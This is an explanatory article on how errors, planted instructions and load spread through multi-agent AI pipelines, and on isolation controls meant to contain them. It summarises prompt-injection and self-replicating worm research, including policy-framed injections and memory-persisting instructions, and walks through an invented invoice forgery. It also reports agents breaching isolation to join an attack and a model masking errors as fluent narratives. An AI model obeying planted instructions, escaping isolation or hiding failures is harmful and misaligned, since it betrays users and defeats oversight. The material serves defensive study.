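# Containing cascading failures in multi-agent AI pipelines: isolation, circuit breakers and rate limits

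## What a multi-agent pipeline is and how one failure becomes many

A multi-agent pipeline is a system in which several AI agents work on one task and one agent's output becomes another's input. An agent here means a language model (a program that generates text in response to text) together with software that runs it in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides the loop into three steps: the model plans how to make progress on the task, acts through its tools, and observes the outcome before planning again. The tools are ordinary programs such as a web search, a database, an email account or a payment system. Through them, a mistake in the model's text can have real-world effects.

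At each step, the model receives a text called its context, which holds the user's request, the developer's instructions, tool results and any messages from other agents. The model has no fully reliable way to tell which parts carry authority. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone without authority plants instructions in an agent's input and the agent follows them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the agency wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a phishing email whose text causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

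A handoff is the passing of a message, file or task from one agent to another. Microsoft (2025) gives the example of a customer-support agent that answers a general inquiry and then transfers the conversation to a technical or billing agent. A handoff can be free text or a form with fixed fields. Agents can also affect each other without sending a message, as when one writes to a file that another later reads. Reid and colleagues count every such channel as a link.

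Many pipelines have an orchestrator, an agent or ordinary program that divides the task, assigns the parts to workers and collects the results. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), the orchestrator also monitors progress and exchanges findings with the workers. Orchestrators vary in how much they decide. In the pattern that needs the least manual setup in Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026), the developer supplies a goal, a manager agent and a set of specialists, and the manager works out how the team should proceed.

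Multi-agent systems are still less common than the attention to them suggests. Reid and colleagues consulted Australian and other industry representatives in mid-2026 and found that organisations had many agents but rarely connected them deliberately. Coding tools were the main exception, since they start worker agents to handle sub-tasks in parallel.

### Chain, star and mesh

In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next. In a star, one agent is the hub, and the others exchange messages only with it. In a mesh, every agent reads every other agent's output. Microsoft's documentation for its Agent Framework lists a similar pattern for each: sequential agents, a manager that coordinates specialists, and a group chat in which all agents share one conversation.

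Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe any arrangement of agents as a directed graph. They number the agents and set *a*ᵢⱼ = 1 when the output of agent *j* enters the context of agent *i*, and 0 otherwise. Counting the ones gives the number of links a fault can travel along. Five agents have 4 links in a chain, 8 in a star with two-way traffic, and 20 in a full mesh.

How far a fault can spread also depends on which agent it starts in. In a five-agent chain, a fault in the first agent must pass through four handoffs to reach the last and could be stopped at any of them, while a fault in the last agent can't spread to the others. In a star, a fault in the hub can reach every other agent in one handoff, and in a mesh, a fault in any agent can. These are only the possible routes, and how often faults take them has to be measured. Real systems also tend to have more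 links than their diagrams show, because a shared database or folder connects every agent that can write to it with every agent that can read it.

### What counts as a cascading failure

A cascading failure is a failure in one part of a system that causes failures in other parts through the links between them. With language models, causation is harder to establish than the link, because an agent may repeat a false statement without relying on it, or may rely on one that never appears in its output.

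Xie and colleagues offer a usable test for whether a false claim has spread from one agent to the next. They define an "atomic falsehood" as a single minimal claim that is wrong by the standard of the task. It may be a factuality error, which contradicts the task's reference facts, or a faithfulness error, which the evidence available to the agent does not support. The next agent has "adopted" the claim if its output logically entails it, or if its conclusion or action would no longer hold with the claim removed from its context. An agent that mentions the claim in order to reject it has not adopted it. The removal test is the more useful of the two criteria because it covers an agent that acts on a false number without mentioning it.

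Their definition covers only false claims, but a cascade can also consist of one overloaded part overloading the next. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, also defines the term broadly. It lists cascading failures among its ten main risks for agents, and SC Media paraphrases the entry as the amplification of an initial defect into system-wide impact.

By this definition, a single agent's error is not yet a cascade. Suppose an agent prints a wrong total in a report. The error starts a cascade if another agent orders stock based on that total, but it spreads no further if no other agent uses the report.

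Agents with no link between them can also fail in the same way when they run on the same model and share its blind spots. Different models can share blind spots too. Kim and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, evaluated over 350 language models and found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Cutting the links between agents doesn't prevent these failures, because they don't spread through the links. But shared blind spots also make cascades worse, because an agent that would have made the same mistake is less likely to notice it in another agent's output.

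Failures can also develop through slow drift. Reid and colleagues call it shared-understanding drift when agents keep adapting to one another until their common vocabulary, conventions or files no longer match the facts. For example, an agent that compares prices might accept slightly larger discrepancies each week because it accepted similar ones the week before. Each step looks reasonable, and an investigator who works backwards finds no first error.

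In practice the categories overlap. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a matching name, and every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The episode began as a cascade, with an identifiable first error, and became drift once the agents accepted that the list was real. A shared model cannot be the whole explanation, since the agents ran on models from different companies.

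### What travels along the links

Three things can spread from agent to agent: false claims, malicious instructions and load. A false claim might be a misread amount. A malicious instruction is text that changes what the receiving agent does. Load consists of tool calls, retries and new tasks that use up the capacity of the agents and services behind them. Unlike the other two, load does damage through its quantity, regardless of what the text means.

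One incident can involve all three. In a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate, a small flaw in the orchestration makes agents replan repeatedly and hand each other vague sub-tasks until the traffic strains the system. Parts of the system begin to fail, agents fill the gaps with invented outputs, and downstream agents accept those outputs as true. One agent then selects a malicious tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system and compromises another agent.

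A control against one kind of failure may miss the others. A cap on the number of calls limits load, but a false claim can do harm without any extra calls. A filter that searches messages for planted commands won't catch a misread amount. Checking each output against its source document catches many misreadings, but fails when the attack is in the source document itself.

A failure can also change form as it spreads. An agent that obeys a planted instruction usually passes on only the result, which looks like normal work. A filter that checks for planted instructions at the next handoff would then find none.

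### An invented example: five agents and one invoice

In this invented example, a company uses five agents in a chain to handle supplier invoices. The reading agent turns each invoice into a form, the records agent updates the supplier records, the matching agent compares the invoice with the company's purchase orders, the payment agent pays it, and the reporting agent writes a daily report. The pipeline processes 120 invoices an hour. Suppliers sometimes change banks, so the reading agent's form has a field for new account details, and the records agent has permission to save them.

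A forger intercepts a genuine invoice and adds an instruction in small print for any software that reads it. The instruction is that the supplier has changed banks and the account below must replace the one on file. The company has no controls in place, and the fault spreads as follows.

| Agent | What reaches it | What it does | What its log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | The altered invoice | Follows the planted line and enters the forger's account as a change of bank details | Invoice read, form complete |
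| Records | A valid form with a new account number | Saves the account in the supplier's record | Record updated |
| Matching | The items, quantities and prices | Finds the purchase order, and everything agrees | Invoice matched |
| Payment | A matched invoice and the account on file | Pays the amount due to the forger | Payment sent |
| Reporting | Four successful results | Adds the invoice to the daily report | Paid, no exceptions |

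No agent exceeds its permissions. The forger could not change the supplier's record himself, so he got the pipeline to do it, a pattern that security engineers call a confused deputy. The planted instruction reaches only the reading agent, which passes on a false account number in the correct field. A stricter format would not stop that error. In the terms of Xie and colleagues, the reading agent's claim is faithful to its evidence, because the invoice does list the new account. But the claim is false, and without it the money would have gone to the supplier.

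Everything that derives from the planted line, directly or through other agents, is tainted. The reach of the fault is all the agents, records and outside actions it has affected, in this case four agents, the supplier's record, the daily report and one payment. The matching agent is not included, because the items, quantities and prices it compares are genuine. The payment is a protected action, meaning an outside action that tainted work must never trigger.

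The failure also keeps spreading after the forged invoice has left the pipeline, because the record stays wrong. If nobody notices for two hours, another 240 invoices go through. Any from the same supplier are paid to the forger, even though they contain no planted text. The rest are unaffected. *Dittany* (2026), which proposes a method for repairing failed multi-agent runs, also describes a chain of affected results alongside unaffected work that remains useful. Shutting down the whole pipeline would stop the fault but also delay every other supplier's payment.

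The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar hypothetical fraud, in which an attacker uses a procurement agent to approve payments without setting off alerts, and the audit logs look legitimate. That agent had far broader access than it needed. The invoice example is more worrying because the payment goes through even though each agent has only the permissions its job requires.

The clean logs in the example are realistic. In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 multi-agent systems and sorted the failures by type. About 75 per cent were silent, meaning the run finished and returned a plausible-looking answer that was wrong or too incomplete to use. Only about 8 per cent were exceptions and timeouts, which software reports without anybody reading the answer. The experiments used small models such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the proportions may well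 differ for stronger ones.

A language model can hide an error even when a program has reported it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studies one personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs. The model sometimes turned an error into fluent, plausible text and delivered it to the user. Despite 4,286 automated tests, silent failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days before anyone noticed. The longest-lasting ones occurred where components connect, and a handoff between agents is that kind of connection. The study covers only one system, so it cannot show how common such failures are.

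### Three controls from older fields

Security guidance recommends three controls against cascades, all of which engineers used long before language models. Isolation limits what a faulty agent can read, change or reach. A circuit breaker automatically stops traffic to or from a component when a measured signal crosses a threshold, and later tests whether to resume. A rate limit caps how many actions of a given kind can happen in a given time.

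Engineers developed these controls for software in which a failing part often produces error codes, long delays or a flood of requests. The forged invoice produces none of these. A circuit breaker that counts errors would count zero. A limit of 120 invoices an hour would let the forged one through with the others, and an isolation boundary that allows the records agent to do its job also allows it to save the forger's account. Do the three controls still contain a failure when the fault looks like ordinary text?

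## How errors and instructions spread between agents

How strong a control needs to be depends on how readily a fault spreads without one. Xie and colleagues estimate the spread with an epidemic model that treats a false claim as the virus. The model separately represents how often an agent picks up a claim from another agent, how often it drops the claim, and which agents read which.

### The model step by step

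The model tracks a single false claim through rounds of messages. For agent *i* in round *t*, *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that the agent has adopted the claim. The coverage, *S*(*t*), is the average of these probabilities over all agents. Xie and colleagues define a false consensus as coverage that stays above a chosen level for a set number of rounds.

Transmission, β, is the probability that an agent adopts the claim in a given round because one particular agent it reads holds the claim. Correction, δ, is the probability that an agent drops the claim before the next round, whether it forgot the claim, checked it or noticed the mistake. The link matrix *A* collects the *a*ᵢⱼ from the previous section, where *a*ᵢⱼ is 1 when agent *i* reads agent *j*.

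An agent avoids the claim in a given round only if none of the agents it reads passes it on. Agent *j* passes it on with probability β *a*ᵢⱼ *s*ⱼ(*t*). The model treats these attempts as independent, so the chance that they all fail is the product of the separate chances of failure. The chance that at least one succeeds is then

*f*ᵢ(*t*) = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β *a*ᵢⱼ *s*ⱼ(*t*)).

If β is 0.37, for example, an agent adopts the claim with a probability of 37 per cent when it reads one agent that holds it, 60 per cent when it reads two, and 84 per cent when it reads four. The probability for the next round has two parts:

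*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) *f*ᵢ(*t*).

The first part covers an agent that already held the claim and kept it, and the second covers an agent that has newly adopted it.

At the start, when hardly any agent holds the claim, the formula becomes much simpler. Suppose that every agent in a five-agent mesh holds the claim with the same small probability *s*. Each agent reads four others, so its probability in the next round is about (1 − δ)*s* + 4β*s*. The claim spreads if 1 − δ + 4β is more than 1, which is the same as saying that 4β is more than δ. In other arrangements a different number takes the place of the 4. Mathematicians call it the spectral radius of the link matrix, ρ(*A*), and the general condition for early growth is

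βρ(*A*) > δ.

Suppose every agent starts with the number 1 and, in each round, replaces it with the sum of the numbers of the agents it reads. The spectral radius, ρ(*A*), is the factor by which the total grows per round, averaged over many rounds. In the five-agent mesh the total quadruples every round, so ρ(*A*) is 4. In a five-agent star with two-way traffic it quadruples every two rounds, so ρ(*A*) is 2. In a five-agent one-way chain, the first agent reads nobody, so its number drops to 0 in the first round. The second agent's number drops to 0 a round later, and after five rounds every number is 0. The numbers in a one-way chain of any length eventually all reach 0, so ρ(*A*) is 0.

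### A mesh far above the threshold and a chain below it

Xie and colleagues fitted the model to runs with five agents and obtained β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025 for the mesh. Since ρ(*A*) is 4 for this mesh, βρ(*A*) is 1.48, about 59 times δ, and a small infection initially grows about 2.5-fold per round. To bring the mesh under the threshold with the same δ, β would have to fall below 0.025 ÷ 4 = 0.00625, which means an agent would have to ignore a false claim from another agent more than 99 times out of 100.

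For the one-way chain, the fitted β is much higher, at 0.92, but ρ(*A*) is 0, so the condition for growth fails whatever β is. A claim that starts with the first agent still has a 0.92⁴, or about 72 per cent, chance of surviving all four handoffs in a single pass. In the actual runs, coverage in the chain reached 92 per cent.

These results are compatible because the threshold separates claims that can keep spreading through loops from claims that eventually die out. A claim in a one-way chain cannot loop back, but it can still reach a payment agent at the end in a single pass. For a protected action, the more useful number is the probability that a fault travels from its entry point to the agent that acts, which the threshold does not measure.

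The threshold can also make a system look worse than it is. When Xie and colleagues placed a filter between the agents to check individual claims, βρ(*A*) stayed above δ in both systems for which they published these figures, but final coverage was 4 to 18 per cent, compared with 76 and 80 per cent without the filter. Coverage could still grow, but it grew slowly and the runs were short.

The paper's appendix gives further reasons for caution. Xie and colleagues wrote the link matrices by hand rather than estimating them from a working system's logs. They ran 20 trials of five rounds for each arrangement. Each trial tracked the spread of a random, meaningless codeword, and an agent counted as infected if its output contained the exact codeword. So the 0.37 measures how often agents repeat a string, which may be quite different from how often they accept a false statement. The δ of 0.025 is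 even harder to interpret, since a meaningless codeword contains no error for an agent to correct. The fit also assumes that every agent starts with the same probability of infection, although in a chain the first agent has the codeword well before the last. When the researchers fitted the model to logs of realistic attacks, β ranged from 0.22 to 0.985 and δ stayed at 0.02 or below, but the curves matched less closely. They describe the threshold as a heuristic rather than a calibrated predictor of risk, which seems right, so 0.00625 is not a target that an engineer could design for.

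Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) derive a similar threshold in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, but in their model extra links raise the risk only if the exposure through each link stays the same as the sender gains links. If a sender instead divides a fixed amount of influence among its readers, the threshold doesn't depend on the number of links or their arrangement. A group chat looks closer to the first case, because every reader receives the whole message.

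Niu and colleagues tested the point on six instances of the model Grok-4.3. Each instance had its own source of information with a stated reliability, and a neighbour then sent it a false report marked as 80 per cent reliable. A third of the instances that received the report adopted it, whether each had two, four or five neighbours. That fraction follows from the set-up, because the model always believed the source with the higher stated reliability and two of the six instances had sources rated below 80 per cent. The experiment confirms that more neighbours lead to more adopters, but it does not estimate how easily agents believe false claims in ordinary work.

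A fixed link matrix is a simplification. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) estimates after every turn how strongly each agent influences each of the others through messages, shared memory, tools and execution. It uses the matrix's largest singular values instead of the spectral radius. The first of these measures the most that influence can grow in a single step. Its value is 1 for a simple one-way chain, so this measure doesn't miss chains as the spectral radius does.

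### One false notice in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues also measured how errors spread in six frameworks, which are software packages for connecting agents. LangChain and MetaGPT ran as chains, LangGraph and CrewAI as stars, and AutoGen and CAMEL as meshes, each with three or four agents. The researchers put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the instructions of the agent that started the work. Every agent eventually adopted the notice in five of the frameworks, as did an average of 89 per cent in LangChain. The teams' reviewers or quality checkers did not reliably stop the spread. The notice advanced one agent at a time in the chains but reached every agent in the meshes by the third message.

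The notice in this experiment was in an agent's own instructions, which carry more authority than anything else the agent reads. The 100 per cent figure therefore measures what happens after one agent fully accepts a false claim, not how easily somebody could get an agent to accept one.

The two star frameworks contained false claims fairly well when they started at a worker, but not when they started at the hub. From the hub, the infection rate was 100 per cent in both frameworks. From a worker, it was 9.7 per cent in LangGraph and 15.9 per cent in CrewAI. If these are shares of agents, as elsewhere in the study, they are lower than the 25 per cent that a single infected agent makes up in a team of four. So in many runs even the worker with the false claim apparently did not repeat it, perhaps because the hub never gave it a task for which the claim mattered.

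Xie and colleagues argue that errors also become harder to correct over time, because later work builds on them. They counted "polluted rounds", a measure of how much faulty material the agents had produced before somebody stepped in. The count was 1.0 for an intervention at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the count is bound to rise if agents go on working from a false claim, and it measures how much there is to undo, not whether the agents resist correction. Still, each step of delay leaves more work to find and repair.

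In a separate experiment, Xie and colleagues simulated an attacker who could insert one message but could not change any agent's instructions. They used 20 tasks from each of three sets (data analysis, step-by-step mathematics and general knowledge) and ran each task three times. They counted an attack as successful if the agents' final product contained the false claim.

A plainly stated claim succeeded at most 12 per cent of the time, except in MetaGPT on the mathematics tasks, where it succeeded 47 per cent of the time. Presenting the same kind of claim as company policy raised the success rate to between 85 and 100 per cent in every framework except CrewAI, and presenting it as an urgent security notice raised it to between 77 and 100 per cent in the same five frameworks. In CrewAI, both versions succeeded only 32 to 52 per cent of the time. CrewAI's star shape can't explain the lower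 rates, because LangGraph is also a star and both versions succeeded there in at least 98 per cent of runs. Xie and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how each framework routes and reuses messages, but they did not isolate the cause.

These results suggest that β can vary for the same group of agents, because it depends heavily on how a claim is worded, and an attacker chooses the wording.

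### Instructions that copy themselves

A false claim spreads because agents find it useful for their work. A malicious instruction can also include an order to pass it on, so it spreads like a computer worm. Researchers published several demonstrations of this in 2024. In one, Morris II, a worm created by Cohen and colleagues, took over one user's AI assistant and sent malicious prompts to other users, for example by email.

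*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng et al., 2024) studied the spread on a much larger scale, simulating up to one million agents that chatted in random pairs and showed each other pictures from their stored albums. All the agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, an early open model that accepts images. The researchers gave one agent a manipulated image that made agents behave harmfully and made them likely to show it next. After 27 to 31 rounds of chat, almost all of the million agents were infected.

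Gu and colleagues derive their own threshold. An agent recovers when newer pictures push the image out of its album, which happens with probability γ per round. An infected agent can pass the image on only when it is the one asking questions, which is about half of its chats, so the infection dies out if β is no more than 2γ. Above that threshold, the time to infect nearly everyone grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents. In the ideal case where every exposure infects and no agent recovers, a billion agents would take only about 14 more rounds than a million. This speed is probably close to a worst case, since all the agents shared one model.

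Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, tested a pipeline in which one agent read emails, PDFs or web pages and passed its results along a chain of agents with roles such as summariser, editor and writer. They paired 120 user requests with documents that carried a self-copying instruction. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, the attack's success rate was about 20 per cent lower than when every agent saw all of it, because a single agent that failed to copy the instruction broke the chain. An instruction without the self-copying part rarely got past the second agent in this setting.

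The attack succeeded more often on GPT-4o than on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o was better at recognising the planted text, but GPT-3.5 Turbo often garbled the text when copying it or did nothing. When a more capable model is fooled by a planted instruction, it carries it out more accurately. Both models are old, and newer ones may differ in how often they resist such instructions and how often they obey them.

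Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in pairs and remembered only what they rated important. With 10 agents, the instruction reached everyone in fewer than five turns on average if it also manipulated the importance ratings. Without that manipulation, the agents soon forgot the instruction, and the number of infected agents fell to zero. In the spread model, forgetting raised δ enough to stop the infection.

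Later attacks remove that protection. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) and *AgentWorm* (2026) describe instructions that an agent saves in its own files. In the systems that *AgentWorm* covers, the software reloads those files at the start of every session, so the agent receives the instructions again. δ is then close to zero until somebody cleans the files. The false bank account in the invoice example persists in the same way, even though it is only a number in a supplier's record.

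An instruction can move through a team of agents without copying itself. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) measured how often a web page could lead agents to download and run a program that gives an outsider control of the computer. An attack designed for multi-agent systems succeeded in 45 to 64 per cent of trials across five set-ups, while an ordinary planted instruction almost never worked. OpenAI's models generally would not write and run such a program when a user asked for it directly, which suggests that a model's behaviour on its own is a poor predictor of its behaviour in a team.

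*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) compares ways of attacking a six-agent system. Attacks through tool results succeeded 43 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for attacks through messages between agents, 28 per cent for attacks that spread through the orchestrator, and 19 per cent for direct instructions. The orchestrator attacks did the most damage per success, which fits the difference between hub and worker that Xie and colleagues found. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025), an agent under the attacker's control did more harm than a fixed planted instruction in almost all environments.

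Errors and instructions do not always spread, however. In the group chats of *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), attempts to make agents reveal a secret mostly failed, and when one agent did reveal it, the two others did not repeat it. In another of the paper's tests, an attack that failed in all five trials succeeded in three of five when the attacker could repeat it up to 15 times. The samples are tiny, but an agent that refuses once may still comply later.

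### Why some arrangements absorb errors

Other experiments are more hopeful, but their results differ on which arrangement of agents is best. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent faulty in each of six systems that ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. They tested the systems on programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation. Systems in which a higher-level agent judged the others' work lost the least performance, and chains lost the most. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) corrupted the messages instead of the agents. Across more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, the hierarchical arrangement did as badly as the chain, and the arrangement they call flat did far better than either.

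| Study | Fault | What the researchers measured | Result by arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | A plausible false notice in the first agent's instructions | Share of agents that adopted it | Chain 89 and 100%, star 100%, mesh 100% |
| Huang and colleagues | One agent that makes mistakes in its work | Loss in the final score, out of 100 | Hierarchical 5.5, flat 10.5, linear 23.7 |
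| Zhou and colleagues | Missing, late, incomplete, outdated or altered messages | Share of tasks completed | Flat 53.0%, hierarchical 3.2%, sequential 3.3% |
| Niu and colleagues | One false answer among six agents | Share of the other agents that adopted it | 20% with two neighbours, 33% with four or five |

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies measure. An agent can adopt a false claim without affecting the final answer, and a task can fail even when no agent has adopted one. Zhou and colleagues also count as failures some runs that reach the right answer but lose the evidence for it along the way.

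Systems with the same label also differ in structure. In Huang and colleagues' hierarchical systems, the top agent saw several versions of an answer from agents working on the same problem, whereas the supervisor in Zhou and colleagues' hierarchical system received one message from its only worker. Zhou and colleagues' flat system is a chain with an extra link that carries the worker's evidence directly to the agent that makes the decision. Almost all of its advantage was in handling faults in the last handoff of evidence. When the message in that handoff went missing, the extra link raised the success rate by about 66 percentage points. For faults earlier in the chain, the difference was less than one point.

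Read this way, the two studies largely agree that a team recovers when the agent that decides has a second source that the fault has not touched. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern inside single runs. In one set of administrative web tasks, 110 runs lost a message containing search results. Of the 82 that later received another table of data, 74 succeeded, while the other 28 all failed. Their flat system has an artificial advantage, however, because the extra line carries a copy made before the fault, which guarantees that a clean version exists.

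An agent in a mesh can receive the same claim from several others even when it has only one source. If four agents repeat the same outdated notice to a fifth, the four copies are no better evidence than one. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes how agents come to treat such agreement as evidence that a claim is correct. The spread model includes the same effect because it counts every repetition as a separate chance to persuade.

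The type of error matters too. Huang and colleagues found that deliberate mistakes sometimes improved the final result, because an obvious error prompted another agent to ask for a correction, which also fixed an older mistake. Mistakes that looked like normal work did more harm. In one example, all six systems accepted faulty code once it contained a comment saying the bug had been fixed. The wording made the agents less likely to check, as with a claim presented as company policy.

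Reviewers helped in one study and failed in another, perhaps because of what they were able to check. Huang and colleagues told agents to challenge each other's work and added an inspector that corrected messages. Together, the two measures recovered up to 96 per cent of the lost performance in a three-agent programming chain. A reviewer can often find a bug by reading or running the code. In the LangChain team of Xie and colleagues, the reviewer saw only what earlier agents had produced, and those documents all agreed with the false notice.

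Removing links between agents would slow the spread of errors, but it would also remove chances to notice them. According to Niu and colleagues, experiments by Shen and colleagues (2025) showed that moderately sparse arrangements can hold back errors and still let useful information through. Niu and colleagues calculate an example with 32 agents that are each right 65 per cent of the time. To reach 90 per cent accuracy by majority vote, each agent needs to hear from 16 others. If agents adopt false claims readily enough, no arrangement can meet that target and also keep errors from spreading. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that agents make mistakes independently, and agents that run on similar models often don't.

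In the invoice pipeline, the records agent overwrites the supplier's old account number at the second step, which removes the only evidence that could contradict the forger. A reviewer at the end of the chain would see a valid form, a matching record and a completed payment, all of which repeat the forger's number or depend on it.

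## Isolation and how much of a fault it keeps in

In the invoice pipeline, the forger's account number reaches the payment agent because nothing limits how one agent's output can affect the next agent's work. Isolation would set such a limit by restricting what a faulty agent can read, change or reach. But the isolation designs that software engineers have developed depend on conditions that a pipeline of agents may not meet.

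### Bulkheads, cells and shuffle sharding

The best-known form of isolation is the bulkhead, named after the partitions that divide a ship's hull into watertight compartments so that one hole doesn't sink the ship. *Release It!* (Nygard, 2007) describes the same principle for computer systems. The simplest case, in the second edition's section on bulkheads, is a system with four independent servers, where a hardware failure in one can't affect the others.

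A bulkhead can also divide resources inside one program. Microsoft's *Bulkhead pattern* describes a program that calls several services through a shared pool of network connections. If one service stops responding, each call to it ties up a connection. Eventually none are left, and calls to the healthy services fail too. With a separate pool for each service, calls to the broken one can exhaust only its own pool, though some capacity sits idle.

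A cell is a complete copy of a system with a bulkhead around it. Amazon Web Services (AWS)'s *REL10-BP03 Use bulkhead architectures* advises that each cell should serve its own share of the customers and share no data with other cells. If ten cells split 100 requests evenly and one fails, the other 90 requests are unaffected. Every interaction between cells creates a dependency that weakens the isolation. AWS also warns against updating all cells at once, since a bad update would then break them all.

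Shuffle sharding gets more isolation out of the same machines. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* explains it with eight workers, such as servers. If all eight serve every customer, a harmful request from one customer can crash each worker in turn as the others take over, and everyone loses service. Splitting the workers into four fixed pairs limits the damage to a quarter of the customers. Shuffle sharding instead assigns each customer to one of the 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 possible pairs. A customer who crashes both workers in their pair then cuts off only the customers with the same pair, or 1 in 28.

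The failure also affects customers on the 12 of the 28 pairs that share one worker with the failed pair. They keep their service only if their software tries again and reaches the worker that still runs. Another 15 pairs share no worker with the failed pair. The method isolates customers much better as the system grows. AWS built it for Route 53, its service for looking up internet domain names, which gives each domain four of 2,048 virtual servers. That allows about 730 billion combinations, enough for every domain to have its own.

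Retrying works when a worker crashes because the system gets an error or no answer. An agent that has accepted a false account number returns a normal answer, so nothing triggers a retry.

The agents in a pipeline are also poor candidates for cells, because they exist to pass work to each other. A company could still make the whole pipeline a cell, for example by running ten copies of the invoice pipeline, each with its own records and a tenth of the suppliers. An overload or a corrupted memory in one copy would then not affect the other nine. Inside each copy, the forged invoice would pass as before. If all ten copies ran on one model, updating that model would change them all at once, which AWS warns against.

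### Boundaries around programs and permissions

Execution isolation is the technique most similar to the bulkhead. Each agent runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment such as a container or virtual machine, with its own files and a short list of network addresses it can reach. If an attacker gets an agent to download and run a hostile program, as in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, the program takes over the sandbox rather than the company's network.

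A sandbox does not check the content sent over the routes it permits. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a system that allows outgoing email, where a planted instruction can still cause the system to send confidential data in a plausible message. The separation between agents can also fail outright. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart during internal cybersecurity evaluations communicated with one another, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

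Authority isolation limits what an agent may do. In a multi-agent system, the basic rule is that a sub-agent's permissions never exceed those of the agent that started it. Otherwise, an agent that isn't allowed to make payments could start one that is. The delegation tree of Zhan and colleagues enforces this rule at every level, but the rule has no effect on a confused deputy such as the records agent.

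Permissions can also shrink during a task. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses a "fence", a rule that permanently withdraws every tool a planted instruction could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. A machine-checked proof shows that the fence prevents planted instructions from causing leaks beyond those the task would have caused anyway. The proof assumes that each planted instruction triggers a single tool call and that the times at which the model obeys are fixed in advance. If the plan itself has to raise the fence, it must do so before the first untrusted read, because raising it later leaves a gap in which the model can obey a planted instruction.

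This kind of isolation prevents agents from doing some tasks. For example, an agent that has to read an email and then answer it can't answer once isolation has removed its ability to send. The proof covers only information leaks in single agents, so it doesn't cover a misdirected payment in a pipeline.

Where an agent must keep a dangerous tool, a person can approve each use, and this is safer when the approval specifies the exact action. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply, but the software records only that the agent may send one message. The agent then follows a planted instruction and uses that approval to send private data. If the approval covers the exact text of the reply, the software rejects any other message. Similarly, a person approving a payment would approve the account number and amount along with the invoice. That helps only if the person checks the account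 number against a source other than the record the forger has already changed.

An authority check at the last step can stop unsafe actions even when an earlier agent has failed. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline with a supervisor, a researcher, a validator and an executor, and gave it 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe. In one attack, they replaced the validator with a routine that forged approvals. Without further checks, every unsafe action went ahead, as the set-up guaranteed. They then made the executor require a signed approval and look up each action in a separate written policy. No unsafe action went ahead, even though the validator was still compromised.

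When the attacker had the signing key, the policy alone stopped every attack, while the signature check alone stopped none. But the policy considers only the type of action and the resources it touches. Such a policy would let the forger's payment through, because paying an existing supplier is a permitted action on a permitted resource.

### Boundaries around what an agent reads

Context isolation gives each task a fresh context, and memory isolation prevents an agent from carrying notes from one task to the next. Together they keep the small print in one invoice from influencing how the reading agent handles the next one. They also keep a planted instruction from persisting in the agent's own files, as happened in the attacks in *AgentWorm*.

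*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a stricter version called context minimisation, in which the software deletes text from the context once it has served its purpose. In the paper's example, a customer's request determines which tool the agent calls. The software then removes the request before the agent writes its answer, so an instruction hidden in the request can't alter the answer.

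These boundaries can't keep out the document that the task is about, so the reading agent still has to read the forged invoice. They also don't cover shared records, where the forger's account number remains even after every context is cleared.

An agent with a narrow context may not receive a rule it needs. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, cite a study by Li and Wang in which the loss of policy facts rose from 0 per cent with a single agent to 85 per cent when an orchestrator passed the work to sub-agents. In *MasDrift*, another study they cite, agents took fewer unauthorised actions when each call referred back to the user's original request, which suggests a partial remedy.

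### Text that may enter but may not choose

Information-flow control lets untrusted text into the system but restricts what it can influence. The software labels each piece of data. In the simplest scheme, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) sets out, the label is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything an agent derives from a mixture of the two is untrusted. Before each tool call, an ordinary program rather than the model checks the labels against a written policy and allows or blocks the call, so clever wording can't change the decision.

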